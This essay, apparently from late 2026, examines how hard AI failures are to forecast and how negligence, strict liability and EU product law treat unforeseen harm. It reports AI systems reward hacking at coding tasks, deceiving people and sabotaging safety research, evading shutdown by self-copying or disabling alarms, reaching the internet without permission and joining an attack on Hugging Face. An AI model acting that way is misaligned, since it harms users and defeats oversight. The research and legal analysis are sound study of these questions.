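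The explanation has correctly predicted some new cases. If a model trained on bad code acts like a villain because that is the character that most easily fits the code, training on other narrow bad behaviour should have the same effect. Researchers have since produced broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. In February 2025 a member of Betley's team suggested replacing the insecure code with a more realistic setting, in which a model earns rewards on tasks where it can cheat. Anthropic later trained a Claude model in roughly this way, and as the model learned to cheat at coding tasks, it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. But when the OpenAI team trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

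Other results are harder to reconcile with this theory. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, after which 5.88 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned. A developer screening for villainous training data would have had no reason to reject those examples. The effect can also be absent where the theory suggests it should appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one study that tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, and another that found rates well under 1 per cent.

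The explanation also doesn't specify what kind of harmful character a model will take on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. It describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested. Developers can now predict that narrow bad training data may cause wider misbehaviour, which nobody could have told them in 2024, but they can't use the theory to predict whether it will happen to their own models.

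### Forecasting failures from training data

Researchers have started to measure how well anyone can predict specific failures. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "If developers fine-tune this model on these data, will this type of failure become significantly more common?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 types of failure, including deception and flattery. Some datasets contain subtly bad behaviour, some are harmless, and some are ordinary training data with bad examples mixed in. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions.

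Leading language models made poor forecasts when the researchers simply asked for them. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0 per cent, about the same as tossing a coin. Models that had to forecast the effects of their own training did worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into steps. One language model searches the training data for signs of bad behaviour and writes a report. Another step scores how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and towards misbehaviour of any type. A simple statistical formula then combines those scores with how often that failure followed training in earlier experiments and how often the target model already showed it. The formula was right 69.7 per cent of the time on the balanced test, whose models and datasets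 were not used to fit it.

Another measure of the forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The formula scored 0.134. About 22 per cent of the test cases were failures, so forecasting 22 per cent every time would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The formula does better than that, but not by a wide margin. It also relies almost entirely on the score for general misbehaviour. It is good at identifying data that will make a model worse, and much of what it adds about the type of failure comes from how common each type is.

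In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects across 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and a desire for power. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models, then measured how the others changed. Training a model on examples of cooperation, for example, made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology.

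Each predictor's score is a rank correlation, where 1 means it put all the side effects in the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available in October 2026, scored about 0.35 when predicting from descriptions of the experiment. Predictions based on known correlations between traits in people scored 0.32. Giving a model a written instruction to show the trait, without training it, predicted the side effects of training with a score of 0.58. The best predictor, at 0.71, was the result of the same training on the other models.

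So developers may learn more from a trial run on a cheaper model than from asking a human or machine expert to reason about the data. This resembles weak emergence, in which people find out what a system does by running it, except that developers run a different system from the one they want to predict. The advantage of trial runs isn't settled. Chen and colleagues' formula outperformed a language model that could see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data, though that model may have used the information badly. Hunter and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The trial has to resemble the real training closely, because side effects differed a good deal between models trained to imitate example answers and models rewarded for showing the trait.

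In both studies, current frontier models forecast the behaviour of older or smaller models. The strongest models in Chen and colleagues' test set included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. These experiments therefore can't show whether the best models of late 2026 are easier or harder to predict.

### Which questions a model will get wrong

A user usually has a finished model and wants to know whether it will answer her question correctly, which calls for instance prediction. People tend to assume that a model that can do hard problems can also do easy ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this assumption on several families of models, now obsolete, by comparing their errors on tasks such as addition and anagrams with how difficult people found each question.

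The models failed more often on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty was a reasonable guide to failure rates, but there was no level of difficulty below which a user could rely on the models. Larger models, and those with more training in following instructions, still made mistakes on easy questions, and they were more likely to give a wrong answer where an older model would have avoided the question. People who checked the answers often missed the errors. Schellaert concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is therefore not a solution.

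Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they call anecdotal. Such examples can show that a problem still exists, but not whether it has become rarer. Those models are also long out of date.

In 2023, some of the same researchers had proposed a research programme called Predictable AI. They argued that developers should care more about whether people can anticipate a system's results than about how high it scores. A benchmark score is a poor tool for anticipating individual results. If a model gets 80 per cent of a set of questions right, someone relying only on that score would give it an 80 per cent chance on every question, although it may be certain to get some right and others wrong.

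*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a way to tell them apart:

1. Written rubrics define 18 scales, each for a different demand that a task can make, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. The scales start at zero and have no upper limit.
2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question on every scale.
3. Researchers record which questions the model under study gets right.
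4. A second model, called an assessor, learns from those records how the demands relate to success. It can then estimate the chance of success on a new question from its demands alone.

Suppose a model nearly always handles questions with reasoning demands of up to 3 and knowledge demands of up to 5. The assessor can then expect it to struggle with a question that has a reasoning demand of 4, even if the question needs only common knowledge and people find it easy.

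Microsoft, some of whose researchers took part, reported that the method predicted success or failure with about 88 per cent accuracy for models including GPT-4o. If a model gets 80 per cent of the questions right, always predicting success would be 80 per cent accurate, so the assessor would reduce the wrong predictions from 20 in 100 to 12. The method also worked on types of task and whole benchmarks that the assessor had not seen, where it had its greatest advantage over assessors that learned directly from the wording of the questions. This matters because users keep finding new tasks. But an assessor estimates only whether an answer will be right, not what the wrong answer will be, so it can't distinguish a harmless error in a drug dose from a fatal one.

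An assessor can also learn in detail how one particular model behaves. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a forecaster to predict how consistently OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, would answer when asked the same question again, and how its answers would respond to changes in the question. The forecaster predicted both better than two frontier models that had only read the material. It also did better on questions about numbers, which had been left out of its training. The researchers trained it further before testing it on entirely different datasets, and its forecasts of consistency were still weaker on one of them. As in Hunter and colleagues' experiment, records of how models had behaved were more useful than a capable reader's judgment.

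### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Whether anyone can predict a particular wrong answer depends partly on whether the model would give it again. Statisticians divide errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and someone asks three models the question many times. The first always answers 110. Its average is 10 too high, so its bias² is 100, and its variance is zero. The second answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but each answer is 10 away from the average, so its variance is 100. The third alternates between 105 and 115, which gives a bias² of 100 and a variance of 25. Its average squared error is (25 + 225)/2, or 125, which equals its bias² plus its variance.

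Suppose the correct answer is 100. If a model always answers 110, a tester who has seen this can predict its next mistake exactly. If a model is equally likely to answer 90 or 110, she can predict the size of its next error but not the direction. Averaging many answers would correct the second model's error but not the first's.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies this to language models. It defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is 0, 100 and 20 per cent for the three models above. The researchers tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even among tasks of similar difficulty. Model size had mixed effects, though in several settings larger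 models had higher error-incoherence.

The paper compares failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and those dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If the trend it reports continues, very capable systems may fail more like Perrow's power plants than like agents pursuing a wrong goal. Testers could then estimate how often a long task will fail, but they would be less able to predict which runs will fail.

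Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. For example, if a model's bias² falls from 90 to 4 and its variance from 10 to 6, its total error falls from 100 to 10, but its incoherence rises from 10 per cent to 60 per cent.

The other reason is that the measure depends on what counts as the same answer. An agent trying to avoid a shutdown might copy itself to another computer in one run and disable an alarm in the next. It would seem inconsistent if we compared its actions, but not if we compared their purposes. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they have few possible answers, but long tasks for agents do not. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did many different things for much the same reason.

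### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some failures require a particular ability. For example, a model that can't write working attack code can't break into a company's computers. If abilities appear without warning as developers build larger models, the failures that depend on them will also be hard to predict. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Betley and colleagues used the word in this sense because weaker models had barely shown the effect. The referee who had found their result unsurprising also thought they were misusing a term from the study of complex systems.

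Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is *p*^10. As *p* rises steadily, the score behaves like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
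|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Counting correct digits would show steady progress, even where counting only perfect answers would show almost no change and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

The jump is still real for users. A bank wants all ten digits right, and the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. But a developer who knew which ability to measure could have predicted the jump by checking how often smaller models got each digit right.

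Later work suggests that the scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth scores. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This warning is useful but short, because developers often increase computing power more than fourfold from one generation to the next.

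Researchers also disagree about whether emergent misalignment appears suddenly or gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that three of the six studies it compares found a sudden onset during training. Betley and colleagues found that the probability a Qwen model assigned to misaligned answers rose steadily after about the 40th step of training. A developer who counted only openly harmful answers might not have noticed the change until later.

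Current models are not much help in forecasting progress during training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the early scores in a series and asked them to predict what came next. Across all the data sources, neither did better than assuming that the latest score would stay the same. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol more about the experiment increased its error by 27 per cent. Where scores had levelled off, the models predicted improvements that did not happen.

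## Negligence and liability when a failure was not foreseen

Courts were deciding who should pay for unpredicted harm long before there were computers. In England and the United States, an injured person usually sues for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the defendant had to take care to avoid harming people in her position.
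2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. Causation: the lack of care caused the harm.
4. Damage: she suffered harm of a type the law compensates.

According to an article in Lawfare, a court applying negligence law to AI would ask whether the developers had been careful enough in designing, testing, releasing and maintaining the system. The court could also hold users at fault for relying on it carelessly.

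Foreseeability matters to the first three elements. People generally owe a duty only to those they could foresee harming, and a reasonable person takes precautions only against foreseeable risks. Judges also treat some harm as too remote from the careless act, even when the act was one of its causes. A maker who argues that nobody could have predicted a failure may be disputing any of these three elements.

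Courts in both countries often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so a shop that loses a day's sales in a cloud outage may have no claim in negligence, even if the outage was predictable.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

English courts once made careless people pay for every direct consequence of what they did. In a 1921 case, dock workers dropped a board into a ship's hold, causing a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court awarded damages for the whole ship, although nobody could reasonably have expected a spark.

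The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, ended that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. In October 1951 the ship's engineers carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, and about two days later it caught fire. The trial judge found that the ship's charterer could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held that the charterer did not have to pay for the fire, because damages are due only if the harm is "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

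Two years later, the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) showed that a defendant has to foresee little else. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left a manhole unattended, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he was badly burned. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Lords awarded damages anyway, because anyone could have foreseen that a boy who played with a lamp might burn himself. Lord Reid said it was no defence that a known source of danger had caused the accident in an unforeseeable way.

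A claimant in negligence must show that the kind of failure was foreseeable, and a defendant isn't excused just because it didn't foresee the specific failure. CrowdStrike may not have foreseen that its program would try to read a 21st input that wasn't there. But anyone who sends software to millions of computers can foresee that a faulty update might crash them.

Liability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. The boy in *Hughes* had lost in the Scottish courts because the judges there saw the accident as an explosion rather than a burn. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, defence counsel told the Lords that a 30-foot flame was different in kind from what one would expect from a small naked flame. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding too fine to accept.

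Other judges have accepted distinctions that look just as fine. In a 1964 English case, a factory worker knocked a cement cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the cover reacted with the heat and the liquid erupted, burning a man nearby. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, so his claim failed. In 2000 the House of Lords rejected such a distinction and ruled for a boy whose back was broken when a derelict boat he had jacked up to repair fell on him. The lower court thought the council that left the boat there could foresee only that children might fall through the rotten planks, but the Lords thought it enough that the council could foresee children meddling with the boat and hurting themselves in some way.

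A claimant can't describe the foreseeable harm as broadly as they like. The oil in Sydney Harbour also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable, but the Privy Council held that this was irrelevant to the claim for fire damage. If foreseeing some kind of harm had been enough, the wharf's owners would have won. Wulf's "here we know" is a prediction that some kind of harm will occur, so it would not make an engineer liable for everything that later goes wrong. Courts had long excused what he was describing, and on this point they probably still would.

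The experiment in which models trained on insecure code became hostile falls between these extremes. If a company had released such a model in 2024 and it had urged a user to hire a hitman, the user's lawyers would say that harmful advice is a well-known kind of failure. The company would say that nobody had reason to expect training on insecure code to make a model encourage murder, and judges have no formula for choosing between the two descriptions.

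The same company would have a weaker case in 2026, because the result has been public since early 2025. Courts judge people by what was known at the time. In 1947 two English patients were paralysed when disinfectant seeped through invisible cracks into glass containers of anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal found in 1954 that the hospital was not negligent, because anaesthetists did not know about the danger in 1947. A textbook had warned of it by 1951, so a hospital that made the same mistake after that could not have relied on the same defence.

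Courts have also warned against judging by hindsight. In 1961 the Privy Council remarked that "after the event even a fool is wise" and insisted that liability depends only on foresight. But judges and juries already know the outcome, so they may find it as hard to ignore as the people in Fischhoff's experiment did.

### How much care is enough

When a risk is foreseeable, a court still has to decide how much a reasonable person would have done about it. Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, ran into a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability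 *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a software company could spend $2 million on a safeguard against a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company would be careless to go without the safeguard. This assumes that the safeguard removes the whole risk. If it removes only a fraction *f*, it saves *f* × $5 million on average, and is worth buying only if *f* is more than 40 per cent. (Economists usually apply the formula in this way, to the extra safety that each precaution buys. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test was somewhat different.)

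Hand's *P* was the chance that a barge would break away. He didn't ask how likely it was that this tug's crew would tie these ropes badly, or that a propeller would make the hole. Similarly, a software company deciding whether a safeguard is worth buying needs only the probability of the class of failure, and doesn't have to list the sequences of events that could cause it. Suppose 1,000 different sequences could cause the $5 billion loss, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The expected loss from any one sequence is only $5,000, which wouldn't justify spending $2 million to prevent it. But together they have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the loss, so a safeguard that works against all of them is worth about $5 million. Sending each update to a few customers first is a safeguard of this sort.

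Even without knowing *P*, the company can work out that the safeguard pays for itself if *P* is above *B*/*L*, which is $2 million divided by $5 billion, or 1 in 2,500. If the risk comes from releasing an update, and the company has released 7,500 comparable updates without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper limit for *P* equal to that threshold. Few companies have a record that long, and updates made years apart may not be comparable.

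Sometimes nobody can estimate *P* even roughly. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is somewhere between $50 million and $50,000, and the formula can't be used to decide whether to spend $2 million. Hand wrote in 1949 that only the cost of care could ever be measured, and often not even that. The statistics needed to estimate the probability, he wrote, were never available.

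In such cases, judges and juries rely instead on what similar companies do, though Hand held in 1932 that a whole industry can be careless. That case concerned tugs that sailed into a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. A company can also be careless by not finding out how likely a failure is. If $50,000 of testing would have shown that the chance of failure was nearer 1 in 100, the company should probably have paid for the testing.

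A court doesn't need to put a number on the probability of harm if the precaution costs nothing. The owners of two ships also damaged by the fire in Sydney Harbour sued separately, and won in the Privy Council in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co* (1966). The judges contrasted the case with one about a cricket ground, where batsmen had hit a ball into a quiet road about six times in 28 years. When a ball struck a woman there, the House of Lords held that the risk was small enough to ignore. The engineers of the *Wagon Mound* could have ended a similarly small risk by stopping the leak, which would also have saved oil, so *B* was zero or less and any real risk was enough for negligence.

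The same fire was ruled unforeseeable in 1961 and foreseeable in 1966 because the evidence was different. The wharf's owners had resumed welding next to the oil. If they had argued that the engineers should have foreseen a fire, the other side would have replied that the wharf's own manager should have foreseen it too, which would have defeated the owners' claim under the law of New South Wales at the time. The shipowners did not face this problem, and they established that oil of this type was very hard to ignite on water but had been known to burn. A finding that a failure was unforeseeable may therefore reflect what the parties chose to prove as much as what anyone could have known.

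OpenAI had more warning than the engineers of the *Wagon Mound*. By late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, its staff knew that its agents had communicated and reached the internet without permission. If a court applied these principles, OpenAI would gain little by saying that it couldn't have guessed the target. It would do better to dispute which precautions were reasonable or whether the harm was of a type that negligence law compensates.

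### Limiting the damage from a crash

In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), law professor Bryan Choi suggests that courts could judge a software maker by whether it built in adequate fault tolerance, meaning the ability to limit the harm when part of a program fails. Courts would then not have to ask whether the maker should have prevented the fault. Choi accepts that some crashes are inevitable and that nobody can demand perfect code. His proposal covers software that controls physical machines, such as cars.

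Choi takes the idea from the law on car crashes. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver sued after a head-on collision drove his car's steering column into his head. General Motors had not caused the collision, but according to a column in Automotive Testing Technology International, the court decided that carmakers can foresee accidents and must make their cars crashworthy. Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had rejected the same argument because cars are not intended for collisions. American courts came to follow *Larsen*, and they generally make the manufacturer pay only for the extra injury its design caused. If a driver would have broken a leg anyway but a bad design left him paralysed, the manufacturer owes damages only for the paralysis.

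In her review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski uses the example of a self-driving lawnmower that runs over someone's foot. Under Choi's approach, the court would ask whether the blades stopped when the program crashed, and nobody would have to find the faulty line of code or show that a tester should have caught it. The approach is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that most of the catastrophic failures they studied in distributed systems involved an error that the software had detected and then handled badly.

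The approach is less useful when there is no safe state to return to, as with an aircraft in flight, which can't stop the way a lawnmower can. It's also hard to apply to a language model that recommends a fatal dose, because the program hasn't crashed and no part of it has detected an error. A court using Choi's approach would also have to decide how much fault tolerance is adequate by weighing costs against risks, as Hand did. That might be easier, though, because a device that stops a lawnmower's blades works after many kinds of crash, and engineers can test it directly.

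### People who rely on AI

The person who uses an AI system may also be careless. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI makes this much harder for injured people to prove. He points out that most AI helps people such as doctors, financial advisers and drivers make decisions, rather than acting by itself, and negligence law already applies to these people.

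Suppose a doctor misses 5 tumours in 100, and a program misses 2. It's reasonable for her to rely on the program, and she may have no way of telling which tumours it will miss. If a patient whose tumour was missed sues, she can say she did what a careful doctor would do. Selbst expects injured people to lose regularly in such cases, because the mistakes are a statistical certainty of the technology rather than the operator's fault.

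He describes three more difficulties. People can't supervise a machine closely for hours when it almost never needs them. AI gives attackers new ways to interfere with decisions that once involved no software. And a system's errors may fall mainly on one group, so a tool that is a reasonable choice on average may be a bad one for some patients.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona, with a backup driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the driver with negligent homicide for failing to watch the road. VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?* reports that Selbst revised his article to discuss the case. The court never ruled on how much attention the law can expect from someone supervising such a car, because the driver pleaded guilty to a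 lesser charge in 2023.

Selbst doubts that courts can solve this by gradually learning how people ought to use AI, as they have with other technologies, because nobody can see why a given answer was wrong. He thinks legislators would at least have to require systems whose workings people can examine. The retired judge Brian MacKenzie is more optimistic. In *AI Tort Liability* (2025), he suggests that existing negligence principles may be enough for AI agents that start actions without direct supervision.

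Selbst is right about the doctor, but the patient may have a claim against the hospital, which chose the program and could have asked how often it fails and for which kinds of patients. Those rates are much easier to predict than which individual patient the program will fail. The patient could also sue the developer. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* predicts that claimants will do so because developers have the most money, and that courts will then find it difficult to decide what the developer could foresee. *Humans Outside the Loop* warns that contracts often protect the companies that build AI from such claims, and proposes moving liability from those who operate the systems to those who design them.

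### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful they were. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had to pay for a neighbour's flooded mine after a reservoir on his land burst, although he had not been careless himself. The judges in *The Wagon Mound* expressly left that rule unchanged. American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that they should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems as such an activity.

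Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, which is expensive, especially when the developer has all the records. Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a system. Suppose a company has installed every safeguard that the Hand formula requires, and there is still a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $5 billion loss, for an expected loss of $1 million. If the company expects to make $600,000 from the release, it will go ahead under negligence law, because it won't have to pay for harm that reasonable care could not prevent. Under strict liability it expects to lose $400,000, so it won't release the system.

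The choice of liability rule also affects who bears the loss when *P* is unknown. Under negligence, an injured person may lose the case because nobody can show that the risk was high enough to justify a precaution. A strictly liable developer has to pay whether or not anyone can show this, which gives it a reason to find out how large the risk is.

The threat of damages works poorly if the loss is larger than the company's worth. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss costs it only $1 million on average, and it saves money by not buying a $2 million safeguard against that loss. Legislators could require insurance, but insurers would need to estimate how often such losses happen. This weakness affects negligence law too. Weil proposes awarding extra damages in smaller cases where a system nearly caused a disaster too large for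 anyone to pay for.

Strict liability can also put a machine's maker at a disadvantage even when the machine is safer than people. Suppose human drivers in a town cause 100 crashes a year, 60 of them through carelessness, and driverless cars would cause 70. Under negligence the human drivers pay for 60 crashes, but under strict liability the maker of the driverless cars would pay for 70. Judging such machines by negligence, once their makers have shown that they are safer than a reasonable person, would remove the disadvantage. The disadvantage also disappears if the machine is much safer. If driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes, as Kusano and his co-authors found for Waymo's crashes with serious injuries, the maker would pay for only 15.

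Foreseeability can matter even under strict liability. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a tannery was not liable under the strict rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* for solvent that contaminated a water company's borehole, because nobody could have foreseen pollution of that type when the solvent was spilled. Many American courts call their rules on defective products strict but ask whether a safer design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent.

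### The European Union's directive on products

The European Union has had a form of strict liability for products since 1985. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the earlier rules with ones that explicitly cover software. As DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes, the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

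An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Only individuals can claim, so an airline grounded by a faulty update would have to use some other law. They can claim only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

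The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and the EU's Court of Justice explained in 1997 that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge and the usual practice in its industry are irrelevant. The new defence also takes into account knowledge that becomes accessible while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example because it can supply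 updates. A company that keeps updating a model may therefore have to follow research published after the model's release.

An English case from 2001 suggests how this defence might apply to software. More than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The blood authorities argued that the defects were undiscoverable. The High Court rejected this argument, holding that the defence covers only unknown risks and does not apply once people know that a product sometimes has the defect, even if nobody can find it in a particular item.

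By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that language models sometimes invent medical facts could not defend itself by saying that nobody could tell which answers would be false. It might have a defence for a kind of failure that was still unknown to science, as the broad misbehaviour of models trained on insecure code was before 2025. It could also dispute whether its product was defective, since people may not be entitled to expect a chatbot to always be right. Courts in EU countries don't have to follow the English ruling.

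Under the directive, manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They can't use this defence if the defect came from software within their control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. These exceptions don't affect the separate defence for undiscoverable defects, but member states may restrict or remove that defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

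A court must also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, if the product does not meet safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court must presume that it caused any damage typical of that defect.

A further presumption applies when the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its causal link to the damage. She then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. Suppose a heating system that learns from its users turns itself up and starts a fire. The owner probably can't identify which learned setting was wrong, but might be able to show that faulty wiring and misuse are unlikely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these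 presumptions.

EU directives take effect through national laws, and some countries have been slow to pass them. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and reported that proposals in Finland and Sweden described the difficulties a claimant must face in less demanding terms than the directive does. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

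The directive doesn't change national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault when AI had harmed them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### American cases and statutes

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in New Jersey to advise judges on releasing defendants before trial was not a product, because it was neither a physical thing nor close to one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI proceed. Her 14-year-old son had used the company's chatbot heavily before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed.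 At that stage, the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through a junction and hit a parked car, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. Juries in two California trials in 2023 had found for the company.

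Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over the 2024 outage. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a more extreme form of carelessness than ordinary negligence. She pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have discovered the error if it had tried the update on a single computer first. This ruling, too, was about whether the allegations were strong enough for the claim to continue, and CrowdStrike denied them.

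Legislators have begun to require developers to assess the risk of failures in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain types. These include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developers or users. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives people injured by AI no new right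 to sue.

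## Whether anyone is to blame for an unforeseeable failure

Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay for harm without deciding that anyone behaved badly. But moral blame is a judgement about a person. If we blame an engineer for a patient's death, we think she did something wrong and that it is fair to resent her for it, even if her insurer pays the damages.

Someone who wants to excuse the makers of a complex system could argue like this:

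1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she knew, or should have known, that her conduct might cause it.
2. Nobody knew, or should have known, that this failure might happen.
3. So nobody is to blame for it.

Michael Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, doubts that responsibility always requires knowledge. He imagines driving carefully and hitting a cat that runs out from between two parked cars. He could not have known it was there, but he thinks he should still stop, see whether he can help and perhaps call the police. But these are duties to respond, and he can have them without having done anything wrong. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, discuss Bernard Williams's similar case of a careful lorry driver who kills a child. The driver will and should feel a special regret, but he is not to blame.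 So blame does seem to require that the person knew or should have known of the danger.

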